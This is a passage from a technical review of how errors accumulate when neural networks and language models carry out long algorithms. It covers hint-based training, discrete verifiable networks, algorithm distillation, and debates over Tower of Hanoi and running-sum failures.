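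Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, used hints differently. Their method, Hint-ReLIC, builds on the observation that a step usually depends on a small part of the state. For example, bubble sort begins by comparing the first two numbers, so the lists 2, 1, 3 and 2, 1, 5, 3 require the same first swap, while 2, 5, 1, 3 requires no swap at that step. Hint-ReLIC pairs each training problem with an enlarged version that has the same next step, and trains the network to represent that step the same way for both. The enlarged problems have at most one node more than the largest ordinary training problem, so training never includes problems close to 64 nodes.

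In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) dropped the hints and trained only on final answers. The network decoded an intermediate result at each step and took it back as input, but training didn't specify what that result should represent. They also removed the nodes' positions wherever the answer doesn't depend on them. For sorting and a few other tasks, they added a loss that encourages the network to treat inputs alike when their elements have the same relative order, as in 3, 9, 5 and 1, 4, 2.

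The table compares scores at 64 nodes. All four columns use the network design of Ibarz and colleagues.

| Algorithm | Ordinary hints | No hints | Hint-ReLIC | No hints, with the 2023 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heapsort | 32.1% | 68.5% | 95.2% | 98.7% |
| Insertion sort | 75.3% | 77.3% | 92.7% | 98.7% |
| Strongly connected components | 38.5% | 57.6% | 76.8% | 66.4% |
| Floyd–Warshall | 46.5% | 40.8% | 72.2% | 42.2% |
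| Bellman–Ford | 96.7% | 93.3% | 95.5% | 95.3% |
| Binary search | 74.6% | 93.2% | 89.7% | 87.1% |

(The last column gives the same figure for both sorting algorithms because, without hints, sorting is a single task.)

For heapsort, networks trained with ordinary hints did much worse than those trained without hints. Hints force the network to follow one sequence of states, which may suit it badly. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova found that a network trained without hints settled almost all the pointers in the first few steps, working on the whole list in parallel. Letting the number of steps grow with the square of the list's length, instead of in proportion to it, hardly changed the score (91.0 versus 90.7 percent, without the relative-order loss). A long run therefore did little harm once the state had settled, as with the looped networks described earlier.

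If errors in different pointers were independent, a pointer accuracy of 98.7 percent would mean that only about 44 percent of 64-number lists were sorted entirely correctly.

More recent networks have raised the scores further, often without imitating the algorithm's steps. *FloydNet* (2026) reports that hints improved its results on six algorithms, including depth-first search, but not on most of the others. When networks trained at 16 nodes were tested at 160, those trained without hints did better on breadth-first search, Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm and minimum spanning trees. In *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), a single network averaged 97.2 percent over all 30 tasks at 64 nodes. It used eight loops for every task except depth-first search, where it used one loop per node and scored 79.6 percent.

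Eight loops are far fewer than the steps that most sorting algorithms take on 64 numbers, so the network must be doing something other than following one of those algorithms step by step. The steps of depth-first search are harder to bypass, because each one depends on which nodes the search has already visited. In the same paper, FloydNet scores 100 percent on depth-first search with hints and 75.1 percent without them.

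### Drift, larger inputs and shortcuts

A network can fail on larger problems in three ways. The state may drift, because errors build up over more steps. A single step may fail even from a correct state, because it involves more nodes than in training. Or the network may have learned a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answers at the training sizes but isn't the algorithm. Removing teacher forcing mainly addresses drift, while Hint-ReLIC mainly makes single steps less sensitive to size.

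Many networks use attention to set how much each node influences every other. A single attention step can fail when there are many nodes, even if there were no errors earlier in the run, because the message from an important node fades. Suppose that one important node gets a score 4 points higher than all the rest. Softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into weights, gives it 78 percent of the weight among 16 nodes, 46 percent among 64 and 3 percent among 1,600.

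Shortcuts can come from details of the training data. The original benchmark numbered the nodes with evenly spaced positions from 0 to 1. Neighbors in a 16-node list were always 1/15 apart, so a network could learn to find the next item by adding 1/15 to the current position. This rule fails at 64 nodes, where the spacing is 1/63. Ibarz and colleagues replaced these positions with random increasing numbers. The string-matching problems had a similar weakness, since every pattern in training was four characters long. They varied the length, and their full set of changes raised the score on naive string matching from 3.9 to 78.7 percent.

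Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, tested whether the benchmark's baseline network performs insertion sort. They fed its vectors after each step to the decoder normally used only for the final answer. By the fourth step, the decoder produced a correctly sorted list for 32 of 64 test lists, each with 16 numbers. Insertion sort itself finished none of them before step 14. The network also predicted the hints poorly throughout the run. This is good evidence that it sorted the lists in some other way, but it doesn't show how.

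A network that departs from the algorithm's steps can still work well. The networks without hints also sorted in parallel, and they did better on longer lists. A shortcut is harmful when it relies on something that changes with input size. A network can have this problem even if it scores highly on the standard test. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova cite work by Mahdavi and colleagues in which almost perfect networks turned out to depend on similarities between the training and test data.

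Drift and larger inputs can also act together. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, showed this for breadth-first search by altering trained networks while they ran. They trained 23 copies of a network, each with a different random seed, on graphs of up to 16 nodes. At every step, the network marked which nodes the search had reached. The hardest test graphs were chains of 64 groups, each containing 16 nodes that were all joined to each other. Searching one of these graphs took 77 steps on average.

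Seventeen copies got all of these graphs right. The other six began correctly, then marked distant nodes as reached long before the search got there. All six had reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs, but 99 percent of those graphs took at most five steps to search, so matching the hints hardly tested the copies on later steps.

Setting the vectors back to zero every four steps, while keeping the marks, repaired five of the six networks, so the problem was building up in the vectors. The networks also received each node's number of neighbors as an input, which was at most 11 for about 99 percent of training nodes and at least 15 in the test graphs. Setting this input to 8 for every node repaired all six networks.

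Long runs alone did not cause errors. All 23 copies solved mazes that took about 400 steps, in which nodes had two neighbors on average. When the number of neighbors was unfamiliar, it determined how quickly the vectors drifted, and a longer run gave the drift time to cause an error. In one of the faulty networks, the false marks began after 48 steps when the input represented about 13 neighbors, after 16 steps for 15, after 4 steps for 20 and after 2 steps for 24.

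Leaving out the number of neighbors solved the problem, as did adding 200 dense graphs to the training data. But when Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi left out that number and also made each node sum its neighbors' vectors instead of averaging them, 15 of 23 copies failed. With summing, a node with 15 neighbors receives a total about three times as large as that of a typical training node, which has five.

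Another design, taken from an existing benchmark's code, seems to have a problem with length alone. Of the seven copies that learned the task well, three started marking nodes too early at nearly the same step on sparse mazes as on dense graphs. One did so from step 18 or 19 on 199 of 200 large graphs from the benchmark's test set. The cause is not yet known. All these results concern one algorithm, so failure rates may be quite different for others.

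### Rounding as error correction

Most classical algorithms have discrete states. A node is either reached or not, and a counter can be 3 or 4 but not 3.1. A network can therefore remove small errors by rounding its state to the nearest permitted value after every step.

Suppose the correct state is a whole number and each step adds random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Rounding restores the right number unless the noise is larger than 0.5 in either direction. That is five standard deviations, which happens about 6 times in 10 million steps. Without rounding, independent errors accumulate, and their standard deviation after H steps is

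0.1 × √H.

Suppose a network imitates an algorithm whose steps each produce an integer, and each step adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 100 steps, the accumulated error has a standard deviation of 1, so rounding once at the end would give the right number only 38 percent of the time. With rounding at every step, about 6 runs in 100,000 would contain an error.

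The benefit depends heavily on the size of the noise. The table uses the baseline formula for the horizon.

| Noise per step (standard deviation) | Error after 100 steps without rounding (standard deviation) | Chance that rounding fails at a step | Horizon at 50% success with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 1.2% | 55 steps |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.086% | about 800 steps |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.000057% | about 1.2 million steps |
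| 0.05 | 0.5 | about 1.5 × 10^−21 % | about 5 × 10^22 steps |

Halving the noise from 0.2 to 0.1 makes the horizon about 20,000 times longer. Reducing the noise helps far more here than it does when errors in the state grow, because each step starts again from an exact value.

Rounding can't repair an error that moves the state closer to a different permitted value. If noise turns a 7 into 7.6, rounding makes it an 8, and the run continues from the wrong number.

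### Networks with a finite set of states

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, built rounding into the network. After every step, each node and edge must be in one of a fixed number of states. For breadth-first search, two node states and two edge states are enough. During training, the network makes a soft choice among the states, and this choice gradually becomes sharper. After training, the network takes the state with the highest score.

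They changed attention in the same way, so that each node receives a message from exactly one other node. The chosen message arrives at full strength no matter how many nodes the graph has.

Some quantities, such as the lengths of roads on a map, don't fit into a small set of states. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova kept these numbers outside the part of the network that does the rounding. The network can identify which of several edges has the smallest or largest number, and it can give commands to keep a number, increase it by one, or pass it to a neighbor and add it there. Ordinary arithmetic carries out the commands, so the network has to learn when to add two distances but doesn't have to learn addition itself.

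They trained this design on graphs of up to 16 nodes for six tasks, including breadth-first search, depth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm. In five training runs with different random seeds, it completely solved every test graph, the largest of which had 1,600 nodes. At that size, an earlier design, the pointer graph network, got 98.5 percent of the pointers right for breadth-first search but got no graph completely right. If errors were independent, the baseline formula, applied to nodes instead of steps, would give about a 3 in 100 billion chance of getting all 1,600 pointers right.

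The networks reached these scores even though Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained them with teacher forcing throughout. As long as the network chooses each state correctly, the next step starts from the kind of state that appeared in training, so covariate shift does not occur. When they removed the rounding but kept the rest of the design, the network did no better than earlier ones.

A finite set of states also makes it possible to prove a trained network correct. A node's next state depends only on its current state and the one message it receives, and that message depends only on the states of the sender and the edge. These combinations are few enough to check every one against the algorithm's rule. Attention needs a separate check to confirm that a node uses the numbers only to break ties between edges whose states make them equally important.

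If every combination passes, the network is correct on runs of any length, because the first state is correct and each step turns a correct state into the correct next one. This holds for graphs of any size, since a larger graph has more nodes but no new combinations. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked their trained networks this way and found that they follow the intended algorithms exactly.

The Gaussian calculation allowed a small chance of failure at every step. These networks have no random noise when they run, so a given combination always produces the same result. Once someone has verified that every combination gives the correct result, the per-step error rate is zero, provided the computer does the arithmetic outside the network exactly.

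### How much of the algorithm is built in

Such reliability requires the designer to know a great deal about the algorithm in advance, because the hints specify which states exist and when they change. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tried to train discrete networks for breadth-first search without hints, none got a perfect score even on the validation problems. The best ones used their states to label each node's distance from the start. A network with k states therefore worked up to a distance of about k and failed beyond it, because it had learned a list of distances instead of a step it could repeat.

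The design also restricts what a step can do. For example, a node that receives a message from only one other node can't average all its neighbors in a single step. Some of the 30 algorithms would need further additions to the network. Training also isn't guaranteed to find the right transitions, although the check would reveal a failure.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos applied the idea to insertion sort, where it is easy to see what they supplied and what the network learned. Their version moves a number to its place by swapping neighbors one pair at a time. They built in the following:

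- The numbers form a chain, and each can move only to a neighboring place.
- Each node has one of six states, such as "left number in the current comparison" or "not involved at the moment".
- The network receives the result of every comparison between neighbors, so it never has to learn which of two numbers is larger.
- A separate mechanism moves the numbers, and the network only decides when to use it.
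- An extra node collects information from the whole chain and sends it to all the others.

Training supplied the correct states and numbers after every step. It also gave the extra node a signal at each step showing whether the number being inserted had reached its place.

After training on lists of 16 numbers, the network sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers correctly. A random list of 128 numbers needs about 4,060 swaps on average, compared with 60 for a list of 16, so the network repeated its learned step thousands of times without a mistake. But when Mylonas and Spyropoulos stopped giving the extra node information about whether the insertion had finished, the network sorted none of the lists, even at the training length. That information was still available in the chain, but training on the states and numbers wasn't enough to make the network use it.

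In this example, the designer supplies most of insertion sort, and the network learns a small table of rules. The example shows that a learned step can stay accurate over thousands of repetitions, but it gives little reason to expect the same from a network that has to discover the states itself, or that imitates a procedure nobody has written down.

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) presents a method that trains a neural controller, uses a fixed rule to extract a discrete model from it, and then verifies that this model agrees exactly with the target algorithm. The proof applies to the extracted model and extends to the neural network only under further assumptions, which limit how far the network's continuous calculations can depart from the discrete ones. The extracted model would be safer to use for a long run. However, verifying it requires an exact description of the algorithm,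 and no such description exists for most of what people want AI systems to do.

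## Imitating a learning algorithm

When nobody can write down the exact steps of a task, an AI system has to find them by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually improves its policy. Some researchers have trained networks to imitate that whole process of improvement, so that a network can get better at a new task while its weights stay fixed. This works on small tasks, but researchers disagree about whether such networks have learned how to learn, and whether a network with fixed weights could ever imitate learning that takes millions of steps.

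### Algorithm distillation

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, introduced the standard method. It has four steps:

1. Train a separate reinforcement learning agent from scratch on each of many tasks, and record every observation, action and reward, from its first clumsy attempts to its last.
2. Train a transformer to predict each action in these records from the stretch of record just before it.
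3. Freeze the transformer's weights.
4. Put the transformer into a new task with an empty context. It picks an action, and the action, the reward and the next observation join the context. Once the context is full, the oldest entries drop out.

The training is ordinary behavior cloning, except that the expert is itself a learner, which starts out incompetent.

The transformer's context has to span several episodes, where an episode is one attempt at the task before the environment resets. The recorded agent's policy hardly changes within an episode, so a transformer that sees only one can at best copy that policy. Over several episodes the agent improves, and predicting its later actions requires inferring what it learned in earlier episodes. When Laskin and colleagues varied the context length, the first signs of learning appeared at about one episode, and near-optimal learning required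 a context of two to four episodes.

They chose tasks that the agent can't identify by looking, so that it has to explore.

| Environment | What the agent has to find | Episode length | Source algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | The best-paying of 10 slot-machine arms | 100 pulls in all | UCB |
| Dark Room | An invisible goal on a 9 × 9 grid | 20 steps | A3C |
| Dark Key-to-Door | An invisible key, then an invisible door | 50 steps | A3C |
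| Watermaze | A hidden platform in a 3D maze, from camera images | 50 steps | DQN |

UCB (upper confidence bound) is a fixed formula for choosing arms, while A3C and DQN train neural networks.

Laskin and colleagues compared the copy with its source and with two other methods, expert distillation and RL². Expert distillation uses the same transformer but trains it only on records of agents that have already mastered their tasks. RL² trains a network with memory directly on the reward it collects over several episodes. RL² trained in the environments for a billion steps, so they treated its final score as a rough upper limit.

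The distilled copy improved with experience in every environment. It matched RL² in the grid worlds and came within 13 percent of it in the maze. Expert distillation mostly failed to improve. Its training data came only from agents that had already learned where the goal was, so the data contained no examples of searching.

The copy also needed far fewer episodes than its source. One reason is that A3C ran 100 agents in parallel and pooled their experience, but the records kept each agent separate. Each record therefore shows an agent improving faster than its own experience alone would allow. In another test, Laskin and colleagues recorded a single A3C agent for 2,000 episodes per task and kept every tenth episode. A transformer trained on these 200-episode records learned much faster than the source, though the source eventually reached a slightly higher score.

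### What an early mistake does to later learning

When a transformer imitates a learning algorithm, the state is everything the agent has learned about its task so far, rather than a list as in sorting. The transformer can store this state only in its context. Its actions also determine what enters that context, so an early misjudgment changes the evidence available for correcting it.

Suppose slot machine A pays a coin on 60 percent of pulls and slot machine B on 50 percent. A learner tries each once. A pays nothing and B pays with probability 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent. If the learner then always picks the machine with the higher average, it will never return to A, because A's average stays at 0 and B's stays above 0. It earns a tenth of a coin less per pull, on average, than it would by playing A, so the harm from this one misjudgment grows with the length of the run.

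UCB avoids this by adding a bonus to each average. In one common version the bonus is

√(2 ln(t)/n),

where t is the total number of pulls so far and n is the number of pulls of that machine. The bonus of a neglected machine keeps growing, so UCB would return to A after at most five pulls of B, even if B paid every time. A copy that reproduced the averages well and the bonus badly might still agree with UCB on most pulls. It would have lost the part of the algorithm that corrects mistakes.

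Unlike a network that imitates a running sum, a network that imitates a learning algorithm can correct a wrong belief as long as it keeps exploring, because the environment continues to supply true rewards.

A copy can also lose what it has learned. Suppose one in the Dark Room has found the goal and returns to it in 90 percent of episodes, and its context holds three episodes. After three failures in a row, the context no longer shows where the goal was, and the copy has to search again. If failures are independent, this happens after about 1,110 episodes on average, or about 110 if the context holds only two episodes. The damage is limited because the copy can find the goal again.

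### A guarantee and its dependence on the horizon

Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, proved a bound on how far a distilled copy's total reward can differ from its source's. If no single reward exceeds 1 in size, the difference is at most

c × H² × (√(log(N × H/δ)/n) + √ε_real).

Here H is the number of steps in the whole history, across all episodes, and n is the number of recorded histories. N is the number of meaningfully different networks the transformer could be, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and c is a constant. ε_real measures how badly the best available network fits the source's choices at a single step.

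The H² arises much as it does in the older bound for behavior cloning. Because n is under a square root, keeping the total difference fixed when the horizon doubles takes about 16 times as many histories. If the network also has to grow with the horizon, it takes even more. For LinUCB, a version of UCB for arms described by lists of features, Lin and colleagues construct a transformer whose depth grows with √H, so log N grows at most as about H^3.5. Taken literally, the guarantee then requires about 180 times as many histories when the horizon doubles.

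These upper limits are probably loose. The transformer is trained on complete histories with log loss, a case Foster and colleagues analyzed by counting whole runs. Their argument would replace H² with H if the transformer can represent the source exactly.

The theorem compares the copy only with its source, so a poor source gives a poor copy however many histories there are. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this limit by training a transformer to predict the best action for each task instead of the action the recorded agent took. They proved that the transformer can learn faster than the algorithms that generated its data. This method requires someone to know the best action during training, and it brings back covariate shift because the data now come from a different learner. Lin and colleagues' bound for the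 method contains an extra factor, √R, where R compares the probabilities that the two learners give to the same actions, multiplied over the whole history. R is 1 for algorithm distillation, but if each step contributed a factor of 1.1 to R, √R would be about 117 after 100 steps.

### Longer histories

Attention needs a lot of computation in long contexts because the amount grows with the square of the length. Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, replaced the transformer with Mamba, which carries a fixed-size memory forward, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length. They used four simulated robot tasks with continuous movements: reaching for a hidden target, pushing an object to an unknown place, running at an unknown speed, and running in an unknown direction.

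Mamba did better than a transformer of similar size in all four environments, by a little in reaching and running at a set speed and by more in the other two. In running at a set speed, the network kept improving after its first attempts only when its context covered the source's entire history, thinned to one episode in eight. In reaching, the network learned faster with a shorter context. Reaching was also the only environment where the network came close to the source's final score. The tests are small, with ten new tasks per environment and three training runs.

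Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, tested memory more directly. Their bandit learner gets 50 pulls, then a stretch of random actions that earn nothing, then 50 more pulls on the same arms. They trained three copies of UCB on histories with 50 empty steps in the middle:

- A copy with a short context lost its early experience during the interruption and had to explore all over again.
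- A copy with a context longer than any training history coped with 50 empty steps, but did much worse with 100 or 200.
- A copy that regularly compressed its older context into a fixed number of learned vectors matched UCB at all three lengths.

The short-context copy failed because the evidence was no longer in its context. The long-context copy failed to generalize to an unfamiliar length, though the results don't show whether the length itself caused the failure or the early pulls had dropped out of its context. Compression can also compound errors, because each new summary is made partly from the last one. Ma and colleagues name unstable training over many compressions as the method's main limitation.

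Such a learner can also be trained on reward alone instead of by copying. *ReLIC* (2024) describes agents trained this way that learn within the context over 64,000 steps.

More memory can also do harm when the task changes during a run. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys this setting. If the goal in the Dark Room moved after 500 episodes, an agent with a context full of old successes would keep going to the wrong place, while one with a short context would recover sooner. Run and Ding recommend measuring how quickly an agent recovers from a change, because a good average score on new tasks doesn't show this.

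### Marks's objection

Soon after Laskin and colleagues published their results, the AI safety researcher Sam Marks argued that the results might show something much simpler than learned reinforcement learning. The tasks within each environment are nearly identical. In the Dark Room, all 81 tasks amount to walking to a fixed square, and only the square differs. The tasks are also very easy. The agent can wander until the context contains one successful episode, then perform perfectly by going back to where that episode ended.

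Marks suspected that the transformer had learned roughly this rule, plus a tendency to act as clumsily as the agent in its context. The rule would explain why the copy learns from so few episodes, since one success is enough. It would also explain why expert distillation fails, because every expert episode ends in a reward and the transformer gets no examples of what to do without one. A copy that trained on finding squares and then learned a different kind of task, such as collecting keys to open boxes, would have convinced Marks.

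The original experiments contain some evidence against the narrowest version of this view. The better bandit arms were odd-numbered 95 percent of the time in training and even-numbered 95 percent of the time in testing. The distilled copy still did nearly as well as UCB, while RL² and expert distillation did badly. In Dark Key-to-Door, which has 6,561 possible tasks, copies trained on 18 or fewer tasks didn't improve at all on new tasks, and the best copies had trained on 1,212 or more. These copies had evidently learned a rule that carries over to new positions, but Marks's simple rule does too.

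Ma and colleagues derive a formula in which an ideal copy infers from its context which task it is probably in, then acts as the source would in that task. If the context holds the complete history, the formula is true but adds little, because the source's next action depends only on that history and not on any further facts about the task. The formula is more informative when the context holds just the last few episodes, because the best prediction then comes from guessing the task and the source's stage of learning, which is close to what Marks described.

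Later studies of distillation mostly kept the narrow design. Beaussant and Mounsif's new tasks differ from the training tasks in a position, a speed or a direction. OmniRL better addresses the complaint about variety. According to *ICR-RL* (2025), OmniRL trained a transformer on a vast number of artificial tasks with randomly generated rules and rewards, and the transformer adapts to a task through its context alone. A rule about returning to a square wouldn't help with these tasks. The method handles only tasks with discrete states and actions, and it needs an enormous amount of specialized training data.

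Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, proposed a stricter test in 2026. It trains a copy on histories that end well before the source masters the task, then checks whether the copy keeps improving past anything it was shown. A copy that had learned the source's method of improvement should do so. Laskin and colleagues trained their source agents to mastery, so their results don't test this. In Ma and colleagues' version of Dark Key-to-Door, weak source agents limited the performance of both kinds of distilled copy. Overall, the evidence supports learning within a family of related tasks, but it doesn't yet show a copy discovering strategies that its source never reached.

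### Byrnes's argument

The test follows from a broader argument that Byrnes made in March 2026, which is that no practical network can learn by imitation how to keep learning. It goes as follows:

1. A real learning algorithm changes its weights, and later changes build on earlier ones. A person who spends 20 years in a field acquires new concepts, which make further concepts possible. This is more than a longer list of facts.
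2. Once training ends, the imitator's weights are frozen. Anything it learns after that has to exist in its activations, the temporary values it computes from its context.
3. To keep up with the learner it imitates, it would have to reproduce in its activations what that learner becomes after millions of weight updates.
4. Imitation training finds the closest match that a transformer can express. An ideal imitator that searched through all possible programs would find the learner's own algorithm, but no real computer can carry out that search. Byrnes sees no reason to expect a close match among the things a transformer can do in one forward pass, meaning one run through its layers.
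5. The only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of updates is to run it and actually change its weights. Whoever does that is no longer imitating.

Byrnes accepts that a network can imitate an expert's current behavior and reproduce the effect of a few weight updates. The dispute is over whether it can also imitate long periods of learning that produce new knowledge or skills.

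Whether a network can imitate millions of updates in one pass depends on the algorithm. One participant in the discussion pointed out that a transformer can carry out at most about one successive step of gradient descent per layer in a single pass, however long its context. To imitate a million updates, a transformer with 100 layers would have to fit 10,000 updates into each layer. But some algorithms have shortcuts. A network can tally a million events in far fewer than a million successive steps, because it can add up many entries at once. Lin and colleagues construct a transformer that runs UCB-VI, a reinforcement learning algorithm for problems with a small number of states. The transformer's depth depends on the length of an episode and not on the number of episodes, although its width grows with the square of the number of episodes. The shortcut works because UCB-VI summarizes its experience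 in counts and averages. Nobody has shown a comparable shortcut for a deep network trained through millions of updates, which is the case Byrnes has in mind.

### Notes, stored activations and reinforcement learning

The main reply was that a language model can write notes, so it doesn't have to learn everything in one pass. Each token it writes carries a conclusion from the last layer back to the first, so a model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can perform up to a million layers of computation in sequence.

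Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context and asked hard questions that the books don't directly answer. Byrnes predicts that it would fail. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and a sentence about any of these means nothing to a reader who knows none of them. A human student would spend weeks on the books, and her brain would change until the sentences made sense. The model's weights don't change, so for every new token it has to make sense of the whole subject again in one pass. In Byrnes's view, the model's own notes don't help, because they are just more text that it would have to understand in the same way.

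A second participant replied that the model also keeps the activations it computed for earlier tokens, and that these can serve as updated weights. If the model writes a clear description of a matrix, the stored activations for that description could make the idea available to every later token. Byrnes replied that stored activations at a given layer contain only what the layers below computed, so an insight from the top of the network can reach the lower layers of a later token only through the text. The participant agreed, but thought that text might be enough if the model wrote explanations its own early layers could process quickly. Byrnes doubts that any such explanation exists for a subject with so many ideas that depend on others.

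The participant also suggested that reinforcement learning could produce the ability by rewarding a model for writing notes it can use later and for noticing when it hasn't understood something. They conceded that current models are bad at this and that the training would be inefficient. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) takes a step in this direction by using reinforcement learning on language models that face the same task over repeated episodes, with the full transcript in their context. But getting better at a repeated task is far easier than mastering a new field. Byrnes also extends the argument to this kind of training, on the grounds that a frozen network faces the same limit regardless of how its weights were found.

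This makes the argument more about frozen transformers than about imitation, as others in the discussion observed. A network with a very large memory that it rewrites at every step could in principle store another learner's weights there and update them. Byrnes grants this, but doubts that training would find such an update rule, or that the rule would run with a reasonable amount of compute. Mamba and the compressed memory of Ma and colleagues are small steps toward such a design.

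Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so both sides rely on judgment about what a network can do in one forward pass. Byrnes's case is strongest for subjects where each idea depends on many others that are missing from the training data. It applies much less to tasks that mostly require recombining what the model has already learned.

### Telling a limit of representation from accumulating error

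Byrnes's claim is about what a frozen network can represent, and it would hold even if the network's mistakes never led to later ones. Lin and colleagues' bound separates the two problems. More histories shrink the term containing n but not √ε_real, which measures misspecification. H² multiplies both terms, so either could make a copy get worse over a long run.

An experiment could separate these causes by giving the frozen copy a true record of the source's learning and measuring how well it predicts the next action early and late in the record. If its predictions get worse late in the record, accumulated error can't be the cause, because the copy hasn't acted yet. Either the network can't represent what the source has learned by then, or its context no longer contains the evidence, as happened to Ma and colleagues' short-context copy. If the predictions stay accurate on true records and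 get worse only on histories the copy produced itself, the problem is covariate shift.

Training on the copy's own histories, as in DAgger, could then help. This takes little compute when the source is UCB, because the formula gives the right next action for any history of pulls and rewards. It takes much more with a source like DQN. DQN's next action depends on its weights, so labeling a history that the copy produced means first training a DQN agent on that history.

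## Language models carrying out long procedures

A language model can attempt a procedure it was not trained to imitate, because the prompt can spell out each step. Longer runs tend to fail, and since 2023 researchers have argued about whether these failures show an inability to reason. Experiments that require no planning suggest that carrying out the steps is itself difficult. They also show where the baseline formula, p^H, is inaccurate.

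### Multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested language models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a dynamic programming problem that involves choosing the numbers from a list with the largest possible sum, without taking two neighbors. GPT-4 correctly answered 59 percent of questions that multiplied two three-digit numbers, and its accuracy fell toward zero as the numbers got longer. The team also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. It became almost perfect at the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included every intermediate step.

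The models answered correctly more often when the training data contained the same partial calculations. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns they had seen instead of applying a general rule.

They also argued that errors would build up in any model of this kind. Suppose a step turns a correct state into a wrong one with probability ε, and a wrong state into the correct one with probability at most c. If s(n) is the chance that the state is correct after n steps, then

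s(n) ≤ (1 − ε) × s(n−1) + c × (1 − s(n−1)).

For a long run, this limit is c/(c + ε). Dziri and colleagues assume that c is far smaller than ε because they count only recoveries in which a step happens to produce the right output from the wrong input. With ε at 1 percent and c at 0.01 percent, only 1 percent of long runs end in the correct state. With c at 10 percent, the figure is 91 percent, as in the earlier example of a run that can get back on track. Their pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on a recovery rate that they assumed and did not measure.

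When GPT-3 multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size missing from its training data, 82.3 percent of its correct final answers came with at least one error in the working. The paper attributes this to memorized answers, which is plausible, but the result also means that a wrong step often didn't lead to a wrong final answer.

The second dispute concerned thinking models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on puzzles including the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving the puzzle with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

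Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and accuracy then dropped to zero. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as evidence of a basic limit on how such models reason.

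*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, made three objections. Some of the other puzzles, which involved ferrying six or more pairs of people across a river, had no solution, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also pointed out. Models sometimes cut their lists of moves short on purpose, with remarks like "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models wrote a correct one for 15 disks, though in only a few trials.

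Lawsen also argued at first that the models ran out of tokens. But a move takes about ten tokens, so 64,000 are enough for 12 disks, and most models failed before reaching nine disks. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also reported that the first wrong move came early, around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten.

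Those mistakes came early enough to largely rule out a lack of space as the cause. The programs show that the models knew the procedure, but not that they could carry out 255 moves of it. Sinha and colleagues conclude that a model that follows the right plan for dozens of moves before going wrong has failed at execution. Their running-sum task tests execution alone.

### A running sum with nothing to plan

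The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the user names one or more of the words, and the model has to look up their numbers, add them to its running total and reply with the new total. The model is therefore given both the plan (which words to look up) and the knowledge it needs (their numbers). With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the smallest models tested were almost perfect on the first turn.

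By turn 15, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the best model tested, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate of about 4.5 percent per turn would produce the same result. Larger models lasted longer in both families tested, Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3.

Sinha and colleagues then tested parts of the task separately. Models that only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two given numbers, made almost no errors over long runs. When models were given each number directly but still had to keep the total, accuracy declined slowly. The full task was much harder than any of its parts, so the difficulty seems to come from looking things up while also keeping track of a changing state.

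Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on. That could happen because the context gets longer, or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. Both happen at once in an ordinary run, so Sinha and colleagues separated them by editing the chat history. They replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones, controlling what share were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

If every earlier answer in the history is correct, any drop in accuracy since the first turn must come from length. Any further drop at turn 100 as the share of wrong answers rises must come from the mistakes, since the length stays the same. Accuracy here means step accuracy, so a wrong earlier total doesn't by itself make the next turn wrong.

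Both effects appeared. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, so scale had largely removed the effect of length, at least up to that point. But their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

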